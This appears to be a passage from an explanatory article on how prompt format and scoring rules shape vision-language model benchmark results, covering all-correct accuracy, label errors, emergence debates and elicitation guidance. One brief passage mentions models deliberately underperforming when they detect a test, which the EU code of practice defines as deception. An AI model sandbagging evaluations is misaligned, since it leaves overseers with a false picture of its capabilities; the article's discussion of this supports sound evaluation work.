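| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.97% | 530 | 1,837 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 64.45% | 446 | 1,366 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.67% | 549 | 2,211 |

GPT-5.6 was the most accurate model overall but made the most errors of the most dangerous kind, about one per reading. Most of these errors were wrong active ingredients, which the model has to infer from a brand name because prescriptions rarely state them. Muse Spark 1.2 made the fewest of these dangerous errors, but it also left more legible fields blank than any other model, so a fair comparison has to penalize omissions as well.

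Somil and colleagues keep the different kinds of error separate. Combining them into one score requires a penalty for each kind, and these penalties are easy to get wrong. When choosing among prompts, Tenckhoff and colleagues took off one point for a wrong value and two for a missing one, but elsewhere in the same paper they argue that wrong values are often the more serious problem because they can corrupt later steps unnoticed. Both views are defensible, and a hospital would choose different penalties from a mailing-list company.

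### Wrong labels and long records

A record can also fail because the answer key is wrong, and strict scoring magnifies such mistakes. If 1% of the labels are wrong and the errors are independent, a model that reads everything correctly will still fail about 10% of 11-field records, since 0.99¹¹ is about 90%. Its field accuracy drops by only one percentage point.

Label errors affect the top scores in VAREX. Barzelay and colleagues removed 610 doubtful fields and estimate that about 1.5% of the remaining labels may still be wrong. If those errors are independent, a model that read every form correctly would be marked fully correct on only about 85% of them. The best model scored 82.8%. On 91 forms, or 5% of the total, none of the 18 vision models was marked fully correct. In a sample of these forms, most of the errors counted against the top models were due to problems with the labels.

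But the limit is probably higher than 85%. At least one model matched every label on the other 95% of forms, which would be unlikely if 15% of forms had a wrong label. Either the label errors cluster on a few forms or the label error rate is below 1.5%. Barzelay and colleagues' audit of the best model's errors attributed only 0.5% to 0.7% of all fields to bad labels, which would put a bad label on about 5% to 8% of forms. That range fits the 91 forms that every model failed much better than 15% does. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore still seems to have real errors to fix. Checking the forms that every model fails is a quick way to find bad labels.

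Fields without a single right answer have a similar effect. In the museum test, human graders agreed least about titles, because it can be unclear whether a reasonable description of a vase matches its name in the catalogue. Leaving out the title raised the share of complete records from 6.0% to 13.3% across all models. Jiang and colleagues report both figures, which shows how much the score depends on the most debatable field.

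Record length also makes scores hard to compare across benchmarks, because a five-field record is easier to get entirely right than an 11-field one. Evaluators can report results by number of fields, or convert all-correct accuracy A on records of k fields into A^(1/k), the per-field accuracy that would produce it if errors were independent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82.8% on forms with about 11 fields corresponds to 98.3% per field, and at that rate it would get about 92% of five-field forms entirely right.

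One advantage of all-correct accuracy is that it stays the same whether a form designer treats an address as one field or splits it into street, city, state and postcode, provided the model reads the address equally well either way. Splitting the address changes field accuracy, because the address then counts four times.

### Scores stuck at zero

The prescription test shows how uninformative a strict score can be on a hard task. The best of its 2,400 readings had a correctness score of 98.3%, so none was perfect. All four models would have had an all-correct accuracy of 0%, although they differed by more than six points in correctness and widely in the number of entries they invented. Strict scoring could also fail to show progress from one generation of models to the next.

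Reporting how many fields were right in each record avoids this. In the human-graded museum sample, 4.3% of outputs had all five fields right, 18.2% had exactly four and 11.3% had none. A larger test also helps, since the true rate could be as high as about 0.4% even when the score is 0 out of 750.

When a strict score does leave zero, it can rise very quickly. The table assumes independent errors:

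| Field accuracy | All 5 fields right | All 11 fields right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | 0.05% |
| 70% | 16.8% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 59.0% | 31.4% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 89.5% |

If each of k fields has accuracy a, raising field accuracy by one point raises all-correct accuracy by about k × a^(k−1) points. For 11 fields, that is 0.01 points when a is 50% and 6.6 points when a is 95%. Steady improvement across a model family can therefore look like a sudden gain in ability.

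### Are sudden jumps real?

This arithmetic is central to a long dispute about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extending the trend from smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many of these sudden gains come from the choice of score. It starts from the common observation that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as the model grows. If a model with N parameters gets each token right with probability p(N), it gets an entire answer of L tokens right with probability about p(N)^L. As N grows, this stays near zero over a wide range and then climbs steeply.

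"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used arithmetic problems to test whether the choice of score can make GPT-3 models appear to gain abilities suddenly as they get larger. Exact-match accuracy on four-digit addition jumped with model size, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell smoothly. With more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy.

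Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced jumps in image recognition, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. They trained small networks of different sizes to classify handwritten digits and characters. Accuracy on single images rose smoothly with network size, but when they gave credit only if every image in a group was classified correctly, an ability seemed to appear suddenly.

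Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, calculate how much the number of fields delays the jump. If the error per field shrinks with model scale λ as a/λ^α, for constants a and α, the chance of at least one error among k fields is at most k times the error for one field. Matching the reliability of a single field therefore takes at most k^(1/α) times the scale. If α is 0.5, meaning that four times the scale halves the error, an 11-field record needs up to 121 times the scale.

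Later work has found jumps that the choice of score doesn't explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on two multiple-choice tests. Performance began to improve only once the training loss fell below a certain level, even when measured by the probability the model assigned to the right answer, a continuous score. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained on addition that differed only in their random starting point. The models fell into separate clusters of better and worse performance even when scored by the loss on the worst token of each answer, a continuous counterpart of exact match.

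*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to how Schaeffer and colleagues counted jumps in BIG-Bench. Their measure divides the full range of scores by the typical step between neighbouring models. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get a value of 8.5, far below the cut-off of 100, though most people would see a jump in those scores. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. Schaeffer and colleagues had said they weren't ruling out real jumps.

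A jump in all-correct accuracy, whatever its cause, matters to a company that can use only complete records. But if accuracy on individual fields rose smoothly over the same range, the jump isn't evidence of a sudden change inside the model.

But a jump in field accuracy can mislead too. In VAREX, the 1-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5 got 28.2% of fields correct, while the 2-billion-parameter version got 85.6%. The smaller model often copied the field list instead of filling in the values, mainly when the list used a shorthand for repeated groups of fields. When Barzelay and colleagues wrote those groups out in full, the smaller model's accuracy on the affected forms rose from 22.3% to 73.9%.

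## What a capability evaluation can conclude from one way of asking

In VAREX, a small InternVL3.5 model looked almost incapable of reading forms, largely because of how the prompt listed the fields. The way of asking can also decide which of two models comes out ahead. Guo and colleagues put the same questions to InternVL3-8B and Qwen3-VL-2B. On three of their four datasets, InternVL3-8B led under separate querying and trailed under joint querying:

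| Dataset | Questions per joint prompt | InternVL3-8B, separate | Qwen3-VL-2B, separate | InternVL3-8B, joint | Qwen3-VL-2B, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCI photographs | up to 16 | 62.5% | 59.5% | 49.2% | 54.1% |
| Web pages | 10 | 70.4% | 64.9% | 44.1% | 46.9% |
| Everyday scenes | 5 | 69.8% | 68.4% | 66.2% | 67.2% |
| Financial tables | 20 | 37.2% | 16.2% | 29.4% | 18.5% |

On the financial tables, InternVL3-8B kept its lead, but the lead shrank from 21 points to 11.

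These joint scores come from runs where the models gave one answer at a time. In ordinary runs on the DCI photographs, the two models scored about 50.5% and 54.3%. Pooling three question orders in the one-at-a-time runs gives 50.5% and 55.2%, so neither answering one at a time nor a single unfavorable question order explains the reversal.

InternVL3-8B's 3-point lead under separate querying on DCI may be due to chance, because the 95% margin on a difference between two independent samples of about 1,600 questions is roughly 3.4 points. The difference in how much accuracy the models lost under joint querying is less likely to be due to chance. In the ordinary runs, InternVL3-8B lost 12.0 points and Qwen3-VL-2B lost 5.2. That difference of 6.8 points has a margin of about 3.2 if the questions are independent, and about 4.6 if clustering by photograph doubles the variance. InternVL3-8B also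 led Gemma-4-E4B on DCI by 7.7 points under separate querying but fell behind it under joint querying.

Most of the ranking held, however. The 14 models in this comparison form 91 pairs, and only four switched order on DCI (one more was tied under separate querying). In three of the four, the lead had been about 3 points or less. The choice between a model at 77% and one at 46% would have been the same with either way of asking.

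A VLM's measured accuracy therefore depends on the model, the way of asking and the scoring rule. The statement "InternVL3-8B scores 62.5%" leaves out the last two. This omission matters little when the gap between models is wide, but it can mislead when the gap is only a few points.

### How much wording and scoring matter

Researchers had already reached a similar conclusion by varying the wording of prompts for text models. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks with about 5,000 rewordings of the instructions. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. On 15 of 25 tasks, at least one pair of rewordings ranked the models in mostly opposite orders.

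Some of this instability comes from the grading. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 differently worded prompts. One common way to grade multiple-choice questions ignores what the model writes and compares the probabilities it assigns to the options. With this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt. When a second language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation across prompts fell from 28 points to 0.5. The average correlation between the rankings from different prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models. On GPQA Diamond, a much harder science test, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50.

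Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of scoring, but their human graders' results fit that conclusion less well. On 27% of the questions the graders checked, and 48% of those from GPQA Diamond, at least one of the 12 prompts changed whether the answer was right. Better grading seems to stabilise averages and rankings much more than individual answers, as one would expect from the repair and damage rates.

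*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) also found that scoring mattered most. It tested 12 open models on 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 set-ups that evaluators might reasonably use, varying the order of the options, the prompt format and the scoring method. Gemma-4-31B scored between 31% and 89%, depending on the set-up. Four models came first in at least one set-up, but two of them together won 24 of the 26. The other two won one each, by margins of one and three questions.

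Parupudi also measured the share of questions each model got right in all 26 set-ups and the share it got right in at least one. For Gemma-4-31B, these were 4% and 98%. The first share is an all-correct score with set-ups in place of fields, so it falls as the evaluator adds set-ups. The second is even less informative, because a model that guessed at random each time would get more than 99.9% of four-option questions right at least once in 26 tries.

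When a language model judges the answers, the wording of the judge's prompt can also affect the results. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that under five wordings of that prompt, models changed rank in 43.3% of comparisons on one question-answering test, and GPT-4o placed anywhere from first to third. The study used four models and 100 questions per task, so small differences could easily produce such changes.

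VLMs are sensitive to even smaller details. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tested seven VLMs with 48 prompt formats that differed only in the option labels and the punctuation around them. On one dataset, changing the format moved LLaVA-OV from second-lowest to first and changed its accuracy by nearly 50 points. One cause was the way some models split text into tokens. If "(A)" becomes the tokens "(A" and ")", the token "A", which the model has to produce as its answer, never appears in the prompt.

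On another dataset, GPT-5.2-mini scored between 67.6% and 71.8% over the 48 formats and GPT-5.2-nano between 57.2% and 61.4%, so mini scored higher in every format. Qwen2.5-VL-32B averaged only 3 points more than the 7B version and scored lower than it in seven formats. As with Guo and colleagues' models, the prompt mattered most to the ranking when the models' scores were close. Murin also found that switching from the smaller GPT-5.4 model to the larger one changed the answer for the main reason for admission on nearly half of the hospital notes, far more often than rewording the prompt did.

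### What success and failure show

On the receipt with five amounts, the VLM got the total wrong under separate querying and right under joint querying. The correct answer shows that the model could extract the total from that image with that prompt, so the wrong answer doesn't show that it lacked the ability. An evaluation can show that a model has an ability by finding one way of asking that works reliably, but a claim that the model lacks the ability covers every way of asking, including those nobody has tried.

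"Reliably" matters because a single right answer may be luck. Even reliable success may not come from the ability being tested. Some of LLaVA-7B's highest scores came from copying earlier labels, and a model that returns the right tax may have calculated it rather than read it. An evaluator can rule out such shortcuts by changing the test so that they give wrong answers, as Chen and colleagues did with the odd object out and Kawakatsu and Ishiyama did with the false equations.

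A model can fail a test for many reasons besides lacking the ability, including a confusing field list, an output limit, a strict grading program or a refusal. It may also do badly on purpose. The European Union's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, in the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes detecting a test and underperforming in its definition of deception.

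A failure is still evidence that a model lacks an ability, and the evidence gets stronger as different attempts fail. Suppose an evaluator thinks the model is as likely to have the ability as to lack it, and that if the model has it, any one prompt will bring it out 70% of the time. One failure then lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to 23%. Three independent failures lower it to about 3%.

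Similar prompts tend to fail together, so an evaluator may learn little more from three rewordings of the same separate question than from one. Evaluators learn more from ways of asking that fail for different reasons, such as separate and joint prompts, free-form and JSON answers, or reasoning on and off.

### Best performance, ordinary use and comparison

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* that common ways of analysing benchmarks can mix up different notions of performance. For questions about images, there are at least three such notions: a model's best performance, its performance in ordinary use, and its performance relative to another model.

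To measure a model's best performance, an evaluator should first choose a score, then try several ways of asking, including separate and joint prompts, and report the one that works best. The score has to come first because the best prompt for one score may not be the best for another, as with Llama-3.2-11B on the SROIE receipts. If the task needs complete records, the evaluator should choose the prompt by all-correct accuracy and use field accuracy to find out what still goes wrong.

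Choosing the best prompt on the test data inflates its score. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the evaluator tries each on 100 records. Each measured score has a standard error of 4 points, and if the scores are independent, the highest of the 20 will be about 87.5% on average. Using the same records for every prompt correlates the scores, which reduces the inflation. With a correlation of 0.5 between prompts, the inflation would still be about 5 points.

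The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of records and report its score on another. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls tuning on the reported data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, which is the choice of prompt, format and procedure to get a model to show an ability. Its rule of thumb is to use two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. That would leave only 20 to 30 of CORDv2's 100 test receipts for scoring, so it would be better to tune on the dataset's separate development receipts.

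Choosing the better prompt separately for every question inflates the score even more. The repair and damage rates give these figures for the DCI photographs:

| Share of questions answered correctly | InternVL3-8B | Qwen3-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Under separate querying | 62.5% | 59.5% |
| Under joint querying (ordinary runs) | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Under at least one of the two | 68.8% | 67.2% |
| Under both | 44.3% | 46.6% |

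A user could not achieve the 68.8% accuracy, because picking the right answer from each pair requires the answer key. The figure is also partly luck, given how many errors the text-only companion questions repaired. Such a figure describes real use only when the user can easily check answers, for instance by running code. Receipts allow a partial check, since the amounts should add up.

An evaluator who wants to predict a model's accuracy in everyday use should copy the prompts that users send. If a company's software requests 11 fields in one prompt, the test prompt should request the same 11 in the same order, even if separate prompts would score higher. Which score to report depends on whether anyone reviews the records, as the cost formula in the previous section shows.

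When users write their own prompts, no single prompt is typical, and the evaluator needs a range of scores. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimate a model's accuracy under each of 100 prompt templates. They take the median as typical performance. The 95th percentile stands for what an expert at writing prompts could get, and the 5th for what an inexperienced user might. To save money, their method, PromptEval, runs only a small share of the possible pairs of prompt and question and estimates the rest with

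P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

where θ measures how well a prompt works and β how hard a question is. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, this gave accurate estimates for 100 templates at the cost of running the full test about twice.

PromptEval's formula assumes that a better prompt is better for every question. Joint querying breaks this assumption because related fields can help one question while other fields harm another. PromptEval may still estimate each prompt's average accuracy well, but it can't predict which questions a prompt will help or harm. Its percentiles also depend on which prompts are included. If all hundred prompts are rewordings of a question asked on its own, their 5th percentile could be far above the accuracy users get when they paste in a list of questions.

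The International Network recommends always grading the outputs of different models in the same way. Whether the prompts should also be the same depends on the aim of the comparison. A buyer whose software has a fixed prompt should compare models on that prompt. Someone who can adapt the prompt to the model should compare each model's best performance, with the same number of attempts for each.

Comparing models on their best prompts can give a different result from comparing their averages across prompts. On one of Mizrahi and colleagues' benchmarks, models based on LLaMA matched models based on T5 when each had its best instruction, but scored lower on average across all the instructions. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) reports that using the best-performing prompt raised average accuracy by 6% and changed the ranking on five of seven benchmarks. *One prompt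 is not enough* (2026), a study of models that turn text into lists of numbers for search, found that a developer can also distort a leaderboard just by reporting results from the prompt that worked best during development while other models run with the default.

The choice between InternVL3-8B and Qwen3-VL-2B depends on how many prompts a user can run per photograph. Asking 16 questions about a photograph separately takes 16 prompts, and InternVL3-8B is then perhaps slightly more accurate. For a user who can run only one prompt per photograph, Qwen3-VL-2B is the better choice, and it is also a quarter of the size.

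### What the guidance asks for

The International Network's guidance, from July 2026, builds on a NIST draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on that draft until the end of March. The guidance tells evaluators to record every setting they tried, which ones they discarded and why they chose the final one. It also asks them to keep the prompt templates, report uncertainty and choose a summary score that fits the purpose, such as average accuracy for typical performance or a worst-case figure for risk. It doesn't list the number of questions per prompt as something to report, though anyone with the full template could work it out.

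The European code of practice requires developers who sign it to use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises underestimation of a model's capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The elicitation must match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the model's expected use. A single score is unlikely to meet both standards, because a determined attacker will try more prompts than a typical user. The code also mentions repeating a test with varied prompts as one way to show that its results are sound.

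The institute's comparison covers eight developers and records measures such as flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and results from five attempts per task in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These settings matter, but readers can't tell from them how many questions shared a prompt, and often have to infer it from the benchmark. OCRBench and CC-OCR, for example, ask questions in different ways, so a model's scores on the two reflect more than the difference in documents.

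A new US programme, NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, could make this easier. According to NIST, the programme's first three tests use VLMs to analyse images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. In the programme's road map, NIST (2026) promises to publish the dataset, task, model, metric, scores and uncertainty for each result, but does not list the prompt.

### Tests of dangerous abilities

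The difference between success and failure matters most when a developer wants to show that a model can't do something harmful. A low score is then the reassuring result, but a poor way of asking can also produce one. This argument doesn't depend on the subject of the questions, so it applies to tests of hacking or weapons knowledge as much as to questions about receipts.

The size and direction of the effects may differ in tests of dangerous abilities. Guo and colleagues tested fairly small open models with reasoning off, while those tests often involve much larger models that reason, use tools and work through many steps. The International Network leaves tests of that kind out of its guidance because they raise extra problems. A 12-point drop on questions about photographs therefore can't be used to estimate how much such a test underestimates a model.

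Even for plain question sets about dangerous subjects, it is hard to guess whether asking the questions together would raise or lower the score. Related questions might supply useful context, as related amounts do on receipts. But a model might refuse a whole list because of one alarming question, or separately answer a harmless-looking question that it would have refused as part of the list. No published study seems to have compared separate and joint prompts on such questions.

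The arithmetic of all-correct accuracy carries over more easily to attacks with several steps. An attack that needs ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success, succeeds 35% of the time if the steps are independent and there are no second tries. At 50% per step, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, so a test with a few dozen attempts would probably show no successes. Reporting the success rate of each step would distinguish a model at 50% from one at 5%, although both would probably score zero on the whole task. But a model that can notice and correct its mistakes may do much better than the product of its step rates suggests, so the step rates can't replace a test of the whole task.

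Repeated attempts also matter more here, because an attacker can often see whether a break-in worked. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, five independent attempts have a 41% chance of at least one success, and the second figure is closer to the real risk. It would mean little for a receipt, because the user can't tell which of five readings is right.

### What a report should state

A reader needs enough detail to tell which of the three kinds of performance a score describes. For questions about images, that includes the number of questions per prompt, their order and the companion fields, along with both scores and intervals that treat each record as a unit. If the evaluator ran both kinds of prompt, the report should also give the repair and damage rates. Guo and colleagues already publish most of this. For InternVL3-8B on the DCI photographs, an entry could look like this:

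| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Questions per prompt | 1 (separate), up to 16 (joint) |
| Order | One random order per photograph; two more as a check |
| Companion questions | Other questions about the same photograph |
| Settings | Full prompt published; reasoning off; most probable token |
| Field accuracy | 62.5% separate, 50.5% joint |
| All-correct accuracy | Not reported |
| Repair and damage rates | 16.8% and 29.2% |
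| 95% intervals, by photograph | Not reported |

The evaluator could fill in the two missing entries without running the model again, by grouping the stored answers by photograph. With up to 16 questions per photograph, this model's all-correct accuracy would probably be close to zero, so the number of right answers per photograph would be more useful. An evaluator who has run only one kind of prompt can't calculate repair or damage, and should report the result as the model's accuracy with that prompt.
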